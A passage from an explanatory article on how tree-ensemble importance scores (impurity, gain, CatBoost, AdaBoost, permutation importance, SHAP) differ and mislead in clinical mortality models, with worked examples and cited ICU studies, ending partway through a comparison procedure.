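Lactate's score for the same split is 0.061 by impurity, 16.3 by gain and 25.4 by PredictionValuesChange before rescaling. Converting these scores to a common scale would not make them equivalent, because they measure different things. Impurity decrease measures how well a split separates deaths from survivals. Gain measures how much the split corrects the errors of the earlier trees. A split count measures only how often the program chose the predictor, and PredictionValuesChange measures how much the predictions vary.

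Such differences also appear in real records. La Cava and colleagues used data from 899,128 patients of Geisinger, a US health system, to predict seven diagnoses, including diabetes and kidney disease. They compared built-in scores from random forests and XGBoost with logistic regression coefficients, tests of one predictor at a time, and permutation importance, which shuffles a predictor's values. The methods generally agreed poorly about which predictors mattered, even when the models were about equally accurate. Some of this disagreement will have come from differences between the models rather than the formulas.

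None of the scores shows whether a predictor raises or lowers the predicted risk. If low lactate had marked the 30 patients with 14 deaths, the impurity decrease would still be 0.061 and the gain 16.3. If the CatBoost tree had subtracted 0.8 and added 0.3, instead of adding 0.8 and subtracting 0.3, the squares would still give 25.4. AdaBoost's votes are positive whichever answer the tree associates with death. LossFunctionChange can be negative, but a negative value means that the predictor made the predictions worse, not that it protected patients.

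Apart from LossFunctionChange, the scores also depend entirely on the training data. They come from the fitted trees and stored patient counts, so data from new patients does not change them. If the trees used a predictor to fit chance patterns in the training data, that fit still raises the predictor's score. Even LossFunctionChange uses the training data when the user has supplied both training and validation sets.

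### The advantage of many split points

The program can split patients by a yes/no diagnosis in only one way, but it can split them by a laboratory value between any two neighbouring results, and it keeps the best cut-off. Trying more cut-offs makes a useless predictor more likely to look useful by chance. Strobl and colleagues demonstrated this bias in random forests in 2007, using simulated predictors unrelated to the outcome.

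An example with four patients, two of whom die, shows the bias. Suppose that neither a diagnosis nor a laboratory value is related to who dies, and that two of the patients have the diagnosis. The two deaths can fall among the four patients in six equally likely ways. In two of the six, the diagnosis separates deaths from survivals perfectly and lowers impurity by 0.5. In the other four, one death occurs among the patients with the diagnosis and one among those without it, so impurity does not fall. The average decrease is 0.5 × 2/6 = 0.167.

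Each patient has a different laboratory value, so the program can cut after the lowest, second or third value. In two of the six arrangements, both deaths are at one end of the range, and the middle cut lowers impurity by 0.5. In the other four, the best cut separates one patient at the end from the other three and lowers impurity by 0.167. The average reduction is (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.167)/6 = 0.278. The laboratory value therefore scores two thirds higher than the diagnosis, although neither helps predict death.

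At the top of a tree trained on 100,000 admissions, lucky cut-offs like these would produce only tiny decreases. Further down, a question may apply to only a few dozen patients, so chance matters more. The scikit-learn documentation warns that impurity-based scores can be misleading for predictors with many unique values. La Cava and colleagues describe a related problem from genetics, where Gini importance favours variants whose less common form is found in more people.

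Split counts also favour laboratory values for a reason that does not depend on chance. A tree can usefully split on diabetes status only once along any path, but it can split on lactate several times, for example at 4, then at 8 among patients above 4 and at 2 among the rest. According to MLJAR, split counts can favour numerical predictors and those with many distinct values. In the table above, the yes/no predictor had the fewest splits and by far the highest average gain.

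Intensive care studies often mix yes/no predictors with numerical measurements. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction*, Muşat, Bunea and colleagues (2026) used records of 12,286 hospital stays in Bucharest. They grouped the diagnosis codes into 14 yes/no categories of illness and added laboratory results such as urea, platelets and the percentage of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. They ranked predictors by SHAP values instead of a built-in score, and found that respiratory and cardiovascular illness were the top two signs of a higher risk of death. In a ranking by number of splits, both would have been at a disadvantage against urea and platelets.

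This bias inflates some predictors' scores relative to the information they carry. Even if a researcher corrected it perfectly, for example by giving every predictor the same number of cut-offs, the scores would still rank predictors by their association with the outcome.

### What the formulas leave out

CatBoost calculates PredictionValuesChange by comparing the values the model assigned to different patients, some with high lactate and some with low. Its documentation describes the score as showing how much "the prediction changes if the feature value changes". Although this sounds like a statement about an intervention, no patient's lactate changes, and the score concerns the prediction, not the patient's survival.

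Similarly, the other formulas use death rates, predicted probabilities, leaf values, classification errors and numbers of patients, all of which a program can get from the records and the fitted trees. Like the losses used in training, these formulas contain no term for what would happen if a doctor changed a predictor.

A predictor can rank at the top because it nearly restates the outcome. Rezapour (2021), in *A Machine Learning Analysis of Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, used survey answers from US healthcare workers (273 responses after cleaning) to predict how their drinking had changed during the pandemic. The two strongest predictors in XGBoost were how often people drank in January 2020 and in the last month, and LightGBM also relied heavily on both. Comparing these two answers almost gives the change in drinking.

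Rezapour then removed both questions and retrained XGBoost, and a change in sleep patterns ranked first. Poor sleep may lead people to drink, drinking may disturb their sleep, or stress may cause both, and the importance score would be high in each case. The paper concludes from the scores and from statistical tests of association that school closures, changed work schedules and exposure to news about the pandemic "may lead to an increase in alcohol use". Neither the scores nor the tests can support a causal claim without further assumptions.

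In the example of the 100 patients, lactate might itself cause death, or it might only accompany the illness that does, like C-reactive protein in the earlier causal graph. Either could produce 14 deaths among the 30 patients with high lactate and 6 among the other 70. Given the same records and settings, the programs would build the same trees and give lactate the same scores in both cases.

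## What SHAP and permutation importance add

Researchers calculate permutation importance and SHAP values by changing or withholding a finished model's inputs and seeing how its output changes, rather than by using a program's record of how it built its trees. Both methods therefore work with any kind of model, and with patients who were not in the training data.

### Shuffling one predictor

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, for random forests. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives a version for any model:

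1. Choose a measure of accuracy, such as AUROC, and calculate it for the model on a set of patients.
2. Shuffle one predictor's column, so that patients receive each other's values. Leave the outcomes and the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled records, without retraining it, and calculate the accuracy again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times. The importance is the original accuracy minus the average accuracy after shuffling.

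A model that ranks the 100 invented patients from the previous section only by whether their lactate is above 4 has an AUROC of 0.75. Once the lactate values are shuffled among patients, they are unrelated to who died, so the AUROC averages 0.5. Lactate's permutation importance is the difference, 0.25.

When permutation importance is calculated on new patients, chance patterns in the training data don't inflate a predictor's score. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the method also avoids the bias of impurity scores towards predictors with many distinct values. The scores still depend on how accuracy is measured, particularly when the outcome is uncommon. They also depend on the model, so a predictor that contributes little to a poor model may be very important in a good one.

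Bukhari, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Early Prediction of Multi-Label Care Escalation Triggers in the Intensive Care Unit*, applied permutation importance to an XGBoost model trained and tested on 85,242 MIMIC-IV stays. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict four kinds of deterioration over the next two days. For kidney problems, the latest creatinine level had an importance score of 0.394, and the next-highest score was 0.003. The team had defined a kidney problem as a rise in creatinine to a peak above a set level, so the top predictor was an earlier measurement of the same substance used to define the outcome.

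### Substitutes and impossible patients

Correlated predictors cause two problems. Suppose the 100 patients' records also include blood acidity, which is abnormal in exactly the 30 patients with high lactate, and the model ranks patients by how many of the two results are abnormal. The model's AUROC is still 0.75, but shuffling lactate now lowers it only to about 0.70, because acidity still identifies the sicker patients. Lactate's importance therefore falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. Acidity gets the same score, so a reader might conclude that neither matters much.

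scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows this with breast cancer data. A random forest classifies 97% of test cases correctly, yet shuffling any one predictor in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. When the developers grouped the correlated predictors and retrained the model with one from each group, it was still 97% accurate.

Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In Bukhari and colleagues' data, shuffling the mean respiratory rate could give a patient a mean above their own maximum. A model has no training examples of such patients, so it has to extrapolate.

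Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on one predictor, x₁, plus a little random noise. A second predictor, x₂, was strongly correlated with x₁ but had no effect on the outcome. The random forest still relied on x₂ when it extrapolated. No training case combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, so many trees based their predictions for that combination on distant cases in which both values were low. Shuffling x₂ therefore changed the predictions and raised x₂'s importance.

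In a larger simulation, five of ten predictors had equal effects, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a predictor whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear regression ranked the predictors correctly. Correlation can therefore lower a predictor's score, as in the breast cancer data, or raise it, depending on the model and the data.

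Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the predictor, or replacing its values only with ones that are plausible given the patient's other data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to generate such plausible values. They convert each predictor so that it follows a normal distribution, and estimate it from the others. Then they shuffle only the part that the others don't explain, and convert the result back. If the converted predictors also jointly follow a normal distribution, the new records have the same distribution as the real ones.

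SHAP and permutation importance measure what a predictor adds to the others. This quantity is clearer, but it can hide a cause that acts through another predictor, as happened with smoking in Carriero and colleagues' simulation.

### Dividing up one prediction

SHAP values use a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the predictors, and the winnings are the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

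Imagine revealing a patient's data to the model one predictor at a time. Each new value changes the expected prediction, and the predictor gets credit for that change. Since the change depends on what the model already knows, the rule averages it over every possible order. In symbols, predictor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of predictors, and the sum runs over every set S of predictors that does not include i. v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the predictors in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected prediction from adding i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the predictors in S come before i in a random order.

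Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a model that gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. A quarter of patients have both symptoms, a quarter have neither, and a quarter have each one alone, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both, the two predictors share the remaining 60 points:

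- If fever comes first, the expected score rises from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with fever also cough. Adding cough raises it to 80. Fever gets 20 points and cough 40.
- If cough comes first, it gets 20 points and fever 40.

Each SHAP value is therefore 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points themselves, an equal split was the most common answer.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the Hong Kong model's 66 inputs form about 74 quintillion subsets. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm gets the same answer without going through them one by one. When a tree splits on an unknown predictor, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training patients who took it. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each leaf. It then adds up the results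 for all the trees. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds.

According to the SHAP software's documentation, SHAP values for XGBoost models that predict yes-or-no outcomes are in log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities. A SHAP value of 0.3 would raise a 10% risk to 13%, but a 50% risk to 57%.

Researchers rank predictors by averaging each one's absolute SHAP values over all patients. In the fever and cough model, the values for fever in the four groups of patients are 30, 10, −10 and −30. The average absolute value is 20, whereas the plain average would be zero even though the model uses fever.

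Averaging also favours common, moderate effects over rare, large ones. Suppose a diagnosis adds 3 to the log-odds of death in the 2% of patients who have it, and its absence subtracts 0.06 in the rest. Its average absolute contribution is about 0.12, so it ranks below a predictor that shifts every patient's log-odds by 0.2.

### What consistency guarantees

Lundberg and colleagues argue for SHAP mainly because it has a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that a predictor contributes at least as much as before, whichever other predictors are present, that predictor's SHAP value cannot fall. They show that Shapley values are the only consistent way to divide a prediction among predictors so that the shares add up to the prediction and missing predictors get zero.

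SHAP values are consistent, meaning that a feature's value does not fall when the model changes to rely on that feature more. Gain lacks this property. Suppose a model gives 80 points to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The model is then changed to add 10 points for a cough, with or without a fever. A patient with both symptoms now scores 90, one with only a cough scores 10, and the average is 25. For the patient with both, the SHAP value of cough rises from 30 to 35 and that of fever stays at 30. When the features are ranked by mean absolute SHAP value, cough moves ahead of fever, 25 to 20.

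The new tree splits first on cough instead of fever. With one patient in each group, the reduction in squared error credited to cough falls from 3,200 to 2,500, while fever's rises from 1,600 to 3,200. Gain now ranks fever first, although the only change was to make the model rely more on cough. Permutation importance, like SHAP, ranks cough first.

SHAP's consistency guarantee is an advantage over gain for anyone who wants to know how a model works. But the guarantee only covers comparisons between models, so it doesn't show what causes patients' outcomes. If a model uses cough to predict risk, a cough medicine could lower the risk score without curing the infection behind the cough.

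### Breaking or keeping the correlation

The formula leaves open how to calculate v(S), the expected prediction when some predictors are unknown. One option is to fill in the unknown values from patients in general, which breaks any correlation with the known values. The other is to fill them in from patients who share the known values, which keeps it. For a model f, a patient's known values x_S and unknown values X_U, the two versions are

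- breaking: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) ]
- keeping: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) | X_S = x_S ].

The choice made no difference for fever and cough because the four groups were the same size, which made the symptoms uncorrelated. It matters a lot when predictors are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of x₁. Both have a mean of 0 and equal 2 for this patient.

| What the model knows | Expected output, breaking | Expected output, keeping |
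|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If the correlation is broken, x₁ adds 2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are (2, 0). If the correlation is kept, whichever predictor comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives credits of (1, 1).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlation between inputs, because an input the model doesn't use should get no credit. They treat the inputs as causes of the model's output, and stress that this has nothing to do with cause and effect outside the model.

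*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes what the two versions measure. Breaking the correlation shows how the prediction would change if somebody set an input to a reference value, which helps find faults in a model. Keeping the correlation shows how the expected prediction changes when somebody observes the input's value. According to the guide, some researchers prefer to keep the correlation because breaking it tests the model on unrealistic combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues make the same criticism of SHAP as of shuffling.

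Neither version identifies causes. Suppose x₂ kills patients and x₁ is a harmless marker that always equals x₂. The version that breaks the correlation gives the marker all the credit, and the version that keeps it gives the marker half.

The SHAP package's terminology can obscure this. It calls the version that breaks the correlation "interventional" and describes it as following "the rules dictated by causal inference", but the intervention is on the model's input, not on a patient. The package uses this version by default if the user supplies a background set of patients. Otherwise it follows the tree paths, as in TreeSHAP, which only roughly keeps the correlation. A tree that splits on x₁ alone would still give x₂ a SHAP value of zero. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without giving the settings leaves readers unsure whether its method broke the correlation or roughly kept it.

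### Credit for correcting another predictor

A predictor can also receive credit for making another predictor more informative by removing noise from it, which statisticians call suppression. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, the Shapley formula produces a misleading sign, so a large breakfast appears to protect against the disease.

Take a patient with a glucose reading of 140 after a breakfast containing 100 units of carbohydrate, when the average breakfast contains 60. With Martin and Haufe's equation, the two orders work out as follows:

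- If breakfast comes first, the probability of diabetes stays at the overall rate of 15%, because breakfast is unrelated to the disease. Adding the glucose reading lowers it to 2%.
- If glucose comes first, the probability rises from 15% to 61%. Adding breakfast brings it down to 2%.

Adding breakfast changes the probability by 0 points before glucose is included and by −59 points afterward. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, about −30 points, and glucose's is about +17 points. All of breakfast's negative value comes from the model using it to correct the glucose reading.

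Even a harmful predictor can get negative credit in this way. Suppose large breakfasts did promote diabetes, and 20% of people who eat this much have it, compared with 15% overall. Breakfast would now add 5 points when it comes first but still subtract about 57 when it follows glucose, so its Shapley value would be about −26 points. Breaking the correlation would not solve the problem, because any accurate model has to predict a lower risk for a larger breakfast at the same glucose reading.

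SHAP plots for intensive care models also contain odd reversals in the direction of predicted risk. *Prediction of 30-day mortality in heart failure patients with hypoxic hepatitis* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied patients whose livers were damaged by a lack of oxygen. In its CatBoost model, the predicted risk of death rose with creatinine up to 2 mg/dl and fell above that level. Worse kidney function is unlikely to have protected these patients. Suppression is one possible reason, because the model also included urine output, another sign of kidney function. Patients with very high creatinine may also have had long-standing kidney disease, which can be less immediately dangerous than sudden kidney failure. SHAP values alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

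### Two rankings from one model

Sun and colleagues ranked the predictors in this model both by CatBoost's built-in importance and by SHAP values. It was a simplified model with nine predictors, fitted to data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and its AUROC was 0.801 on MIMIC patients held back for testing. The top five were:

| Rank | Built-in importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urine output | Age |
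| 2 | Lactate | Mechanical ventilation |
| 3 | Age | Lactate |
| 4 | Creatinine | Urine output |
| 5 | Variation in red blood cell size | Creatinine |

Mechanical ventilation ranked second by SHAP but was not in the top five by the model's built-in importance scores. Both rankings came from the same model, so the difference must come from how the two methods calculate importance.

Sun and colleagues do not say which built-in score they used. If it was CatBoost's default, PredictionValuesChange, part of the explanation may be that it squares differences between predictions, while a SHAP ranking averages absolute values. Squaring gives more weight to large effects in a few patients. In an invented example, ventilation moves every patient's log-odds by 0.5, up or down. Urine output moves them by 2 in the 10% of patients who pass very little urine, and by 0.2 in the rest. Ventilation ranks first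 by average absolute effect (0.50 against 0.38), but urine output ranks first by average squared effect (0.44 against 0.25).

The real data would fit this pattern. Just over half of the MIMIC patients were on a ventilator, so ventilation could shift many predictions moderately in either direction. Predicted risk, by contrast, rose steeply once urine output fell below 1,000 ml a day. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader looking for causes would start with different variables depending on which ranking the paper printed.

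In the full model, with 21 predictors, Sun and colleagues found the two rankings "largely consistent", with ventilation, age, urine output and lactate at the top. They had used several methods to make their interpretation more stable. Agreement makes it less likely that a ranking results from the way one formula calculates importance, but it is weak evidence about causes because both scores describe the same trees.

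## Why CatBoost, AdaBoost and other models rank predictors differently

Two rankings can differ because researchers used different importance scores or because their models learned different rules from the records. Clinical papers often change both at once. *Development and validation of a machine learning–based model for diagnosing perioperative malnutrition*, which studied older adults with hip fractures, ranked a random forest's predictors by loss of accuracy and an XGBoost model's by gain. The two models' AUROCs differed by only 0.0059, yet decreased appetite ranked second in the random forest and sixth in XGBoost, a difference that could come from either the scores or the models.

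Applying two importance scores to the same model isolates the effect of the scoring formula. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, from Ontario, Canada, did this with a CatBoost model and found that built-in and permutation importance identified similar predictors. In the CatBoost model from *Predicting Complicated Appendicitis*, SHAP and permutation importance both ranked age and a blood marker of inflammation at the top. Sun and colleagues also ranked one model's predictors in two ways, but their rankings differed more. Researchers have to apply one score to several models to isolate the effect of the model.

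### One score, three models

Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, did this with about 58,000 patients from the eICU database. They trained XGBoost, AdaBoost and logistic regression on inputs close to those of APACHE IV and ranked the predictors in all three by SHAP values. They repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the patients. The mean AUROCs were 0.872 for XGBoost, 0.870 for AdaBoost and 0.858 for logistic regression. Some of the ranks were:

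| Predictor | XGBoost | AdaBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ventilation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal response (coma scale) | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Urea | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Elective surgery | 11 | 5 | below 15 |
| Where the patient came from | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Creatinine | 14 | below 15 | below 15 |

The three models shared only two of their top five predictors, but six of their top ten and eleven of their top fifteen. XGBoost and AdaBoost overlapped more, sharing three of their top five and eight of their top ten. XGBoost and CatBoost are both gradient-boosting programs, so this is a fair, though indirect, guide to how CatBoost and AdaBoost might compare.

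When one model is clearly less accurate, as AdaBoost was in *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*, its ranking may differ only because it learned less.

### Tree shape and interactions

AdaBoost often uses trees with a single split. Adding these trees together gives each predictor its own effect, which is the same for every patient. Deeper trees can also represent interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another.

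In an invented example, a patient's true risk score depends on three yes-or-no predictors, and all combinations are equally common:

- Being on a ventilator adds 6 points, and breathing unaided subtracts 6.
- Fast breathing adds 4 points for patients breathing unaided and subtracts 4 for those on a ventilator. Slow breathing does the reverse.
- Older age adds 1 point, and younger age subtracts 1.

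A model made of single-split trees has to give fast breathing the same effect in every patient. The +4 and −4 effects cancel out, so breathing rate gets no importance, and the ranking by average absolute SHAP value is ventilation (6), age (1), breathing rate (0). A model with deeper trees can split on ventilation and then on breathing rate. SHAP divides the 4 points equally between these two predictors, and the ranking becomes ventilation (6), breathing rate (2), age (1).

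CatBoost's default trees are symmetric, meaning that every branch at the same level splits on the same predictor at the same threshold. A symmetric tree with six levels has 64 leaves but only six different splits. An XGBoost tree of the same depth can have up to 63, so it can use one laboratory value only for ventilated patients and another only for the rest. A symmetric tree has to apply both splits to every patient, which favours predictors that are useful across the whole group. CatBoost can still pick up effects in small groups, but it may need more trees.

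### Outliers and wrong labels

AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss that gradient boosting usually uses have the same ideal solution, but during training they put different emphasis on patients whose outcomes were unlikely under the current model. If q is the probability the current model gave to a patient's actual outcome, AdaBoost weights that patient in the next round in proportion to √((1 − q)/q), while gradient boosting fits the next tree to an error of size 1 − q.

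Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of death for a patient who survives, but a clerk records the patient as dead. AdaBoost gives this patient a weight of about 10, compared with 1 for a patient whose predicted risk was 50%. In gradient boosting, the two patients' errors are 0.99 and 0.5, so the mislabelled patient counts only about twice as much. If the predicted risk had been 0.1%, the AdaBoost weight would be about 32, while the gradient boosting error would barely change.

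AdaBoost's later trees may split on predictors that happen to separate a few mislabelled or very unusual patients from the rest. Those trees' votes raise the predictors' importance, even though the predictors help little with other patients.

The two kinds of model can also produce very different probabilities. An earlier study of eICU patients by the same Norwegian team, *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022), reported that almost all of AdaBoost's predictions lay between 0.48 and 0.51. The model still ranked patients well by risk of death, with an AUROC of 0.863. A SHAP value of 0.01 would be large in that model but small in one whose predictions run from 0 to 1, so raw SHAP values are not comparable between the two.

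### How researchers code the predictors

Some programs need a separate yes-or-no column for each category, such as each admission diagnosis. CatBoost can instead replace a diagnosis with a number based on the death rate among patients with the same diagnosis who come earlier in a random ordering. A single tree split can then separate many high-risk diagnoses from many low-risk ones.

Splitting a predictor's categories into separate columns can make it look weak because the columns divide its importance. In their 2022 study, Stenwig and colleagues gave each diagnosis category its own bar in the importance chart, and admission diagnosis did not look very important in any model. In 2023 they combined the categories, and admission diagnosis ranked 10th in XGBoost, 12th in AdaBoost and 4th in logistic regression. The two studies differed in other ways, but adding up the categories' importance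 would raise the rank of any predictor with many categories.

The way predictors are coded can also shift importance from one to another. In *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, presented in August 2026, Zihni, Cisek and colleagues trained CatBoost to predict disability 90 days after a stroke. Their 3,017 European patients fell into three treatment groups, and for each group they built one model with exact measurements and another with categories from clinical guidelines. Blood glucose, for instance, was coded as below 60, 60 to 140, or above 140 mg/dl. They recoded all eligible numerical predictors at once.

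In the models with categories, glucose dropped out of the top ranks, and diabetes and hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) rose, although the patients and their outcomes were the same. This is probably because glucose readings of 145 and 400 now fall into the same category. A diagnosis of diabetes can recover some of the lost detail, so the model relies on it more.

The rankings were otherwise fairly similar. The two versions shared 8, 10 and 7 of their top ten predictors in the three groups. The AUROC fell by about 0.02 in each group, but the drop was statistically significant only in patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs. The team tuned each version separately and calculated SHAP values from one final model per version, so tuning or chance may account for part of the shift.

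Zihni and colleagues had checked in advance how well the other predictors could reproduce each one. Every result was below 5, under their limit of 10, and they concluded that SHAP values needed no correction. Importance still shifted between related predictors, so passing this kind of check does not guarantee a stable ranking.

### Missing values

XGBoost learns at each split which branch to use for patients with a missing value. By default, CatBoost treats a missing number as lower than any recorded one. AdaBoost in scikit-learn usually needs the analyst to fill in missing values first, often with the average. The same missing value can therefore give each model different information.

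Stenwig and colleagues replaced missing values with averages for all their models. The concentration of oxygen patients were breathing was missing for 73% of them, yet it ranked 13th in AdaBoost and outside the top 15 in the other two models. Trees can isolate patients who have exactly the average value, so the AdaBoost rank may partly reflect whether staff recorded the oxygen concentration rather than how high it was.

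In *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) tested how missing data affects AdaBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and other models. They used records of 568 patients with blood in their urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer, and deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random. In LightGBM, the protein that ranked first with complete data fell to fourth with 30% deleted, and six of the original top ten remained. CatBoost's top ten stayed comparatively stable in the whole group and among men, but not among the 130 women. The team filled gaps with averages for AdaBoost only and used each program's own importance score, so these results reflect several of the differences described here at once.

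### Regularisation and chance

Analysts also choose settings that limit how closely a model fits the training data, such as the learning rate, penalties on large adjustments, and the share of patients or predictors available to each tree. These settings affect how much the model relies on each of several similar predictors. For example, if every tree can use all the predictors, the model may repeatedly choose urea over creatinine because urea predicts slightly better. When each tree is limited to a random 20% of the predictors, creatinine will often be available without urea, so the model will use both.

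The random seed determines which patients and predictors are used to build each tree. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the effects of such small chance differences can grow. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and they propose that a predictor chosen early keeps a slight advantage over others that carry similar information. In their simulations with five equally important, closely correlated predictors, one predictor's share of the importance grew as they added trees to a single model. Its share did not grow when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

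A larger model may therefore make the ranking less reproducible. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of the methods Caraker and colleagues tested. In simulations, retraining with different seeds and averaging the SHAP values worked about as well as their more elaborate method. They do not claim that this mechanism explains all the instability.

### Equally accurate models, different credit

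Creatinine, urea and urine output all carry information about how well the kidneys are working. In an invented extreme case, the three are exact copies of one another once they are on the same scale and urine output has its sign reversed. The models below then make identical predictions. The figures are the change in log-odds for a one-unit change in each standardised predictor:

| Predictor | Model A | Model B | Model C |
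|---|---|---|---|
| Urea | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low urine output | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three kidney measurements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If urea and creatinine were exact copies of each other, equally accurate models could rank urea first, creatinine first or, by splitting the credit between the two, age first. Real kidney measurements are not exact copies, but they overlap enough for something similar to happen. In Stenwig and colleagues' XGBoost model, urea ranked fourth and creatinine 14th. *Harness machine learning for multiple prognoses prediction in sepsis patients* describes a CatBoost model in which the three strongest predictors of death were urine output, urea and age. Creatinine's absence from those top ranks is not evidence that kidney failure matters less than urea.

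Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that, because of this effect, no ranking can be at once faithful (it reflects the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it puts every predictor in order). Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on urea and another that relies more on creatinine. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either misdescribe one of them or leave the two predictors unranked relative to each other. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

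The theorem applies only where training can produce such opposite models. To see how often it does, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with each of three programs on a breast cancer dataset with 30 predictors, which form 435 pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if its order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. They found 162 unstable pairs in XGBoost, 183 in LightGBM and 160 in CatBoost. These counts include the effect of changing which patients were in the training and test sets. When the team fixed both sets and changed only the seed, XGBoost had 102 unstable pairs.

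Highly correlated predictors could still keep a stable order. One pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped places in only 2% of comparisons. Two measures of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, swapped in 48%.

Similar reversals occur in other clinical data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined the individual models in an ensemble trained on Framingham Heart Study data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the top two predictors in one model and near the bottom in others. Depending on which model a paper reported, blood pressure could have seemed to be the main driver of risk or to hardly matter.

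### How much agreement studies find

Some comparisons find much closer agreement. Li, Hou and colleagues trained XGBoost and CatBoost to identify severe coronary disease in 375 heart attack patients (*Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, 2026). The two SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.978 and shared four of their top five predictors. With 13 predictors, that correlation is equivalent to four pairs of neighbours swapping places. Both programs use gradient boosting, so agreement between them is easier to reach than agreement between either one and AdaBoost.

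*Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.980 between the importance scores of "different models" but does not name the models. Its main analysis used two random forests, one trained on MIMIC-IV and the other on eICU. If the correlation is between those two, it shows that predictors ranked similarly in both databases, but not that different types of model rank them similarly.

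Two models' rankings can also correlate strongly overall but differ on the most important predictors. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which tested models that predict how companies ship goods, found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between the models' rankings of 47 predictors. The correlations were high largely because most predictors barely mattered in any of the models. The rankings still differed substantially on the most important predictors, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. A clinical paper should therefore report both the correlation and how many of the top five or ten predictors the models share.

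A predictor can also have similar importance in two models but push their predictions in opposite directions. In 2022, Stenwig and colleagues compared random forest, AdaBoost, logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the predictors as independent within each outcome group. Importance was mostly similar across the four models, and the coma score ranked first in all except AdaBoost. Temperature was among the top twelve predictors in every model. But for a patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C, the fever strongly lowered the predicted risk in logistic regression and random forest, and was the main factor raising it in naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was the least accurate model overall (AUROC 0.816), but its treatment of temperature was closest to medical theory.

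Many studies cannot show whether models rank predictors differently because they report feature rankings for only one model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) compared five models on 51,598 MIMIC-IV admissions. XGBoost had the highest AUROC, 0.803, but the difference from CatBoost was not statistically significant. Accuracy therefore gave little reason to explain XGBoost rather than CatBoost, but they calculated SHAP values only for XGBoost, so readers cannot tell whether CatBoost would have ranked the predictors the same way.

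### A procedure for comparing rankings

The following procedure separates the effect of the score from the effect of the model, and shows how far chance can move each predictor:

1. Set aside a group of test patients. Give every model the same training patients and the same coded predictors, and leave out any model that is clearly less accurate than the rest.
2. Calculate one importance score for all the models on the test patients. With SHAP, use the same method for handling correlation and the same output scale.
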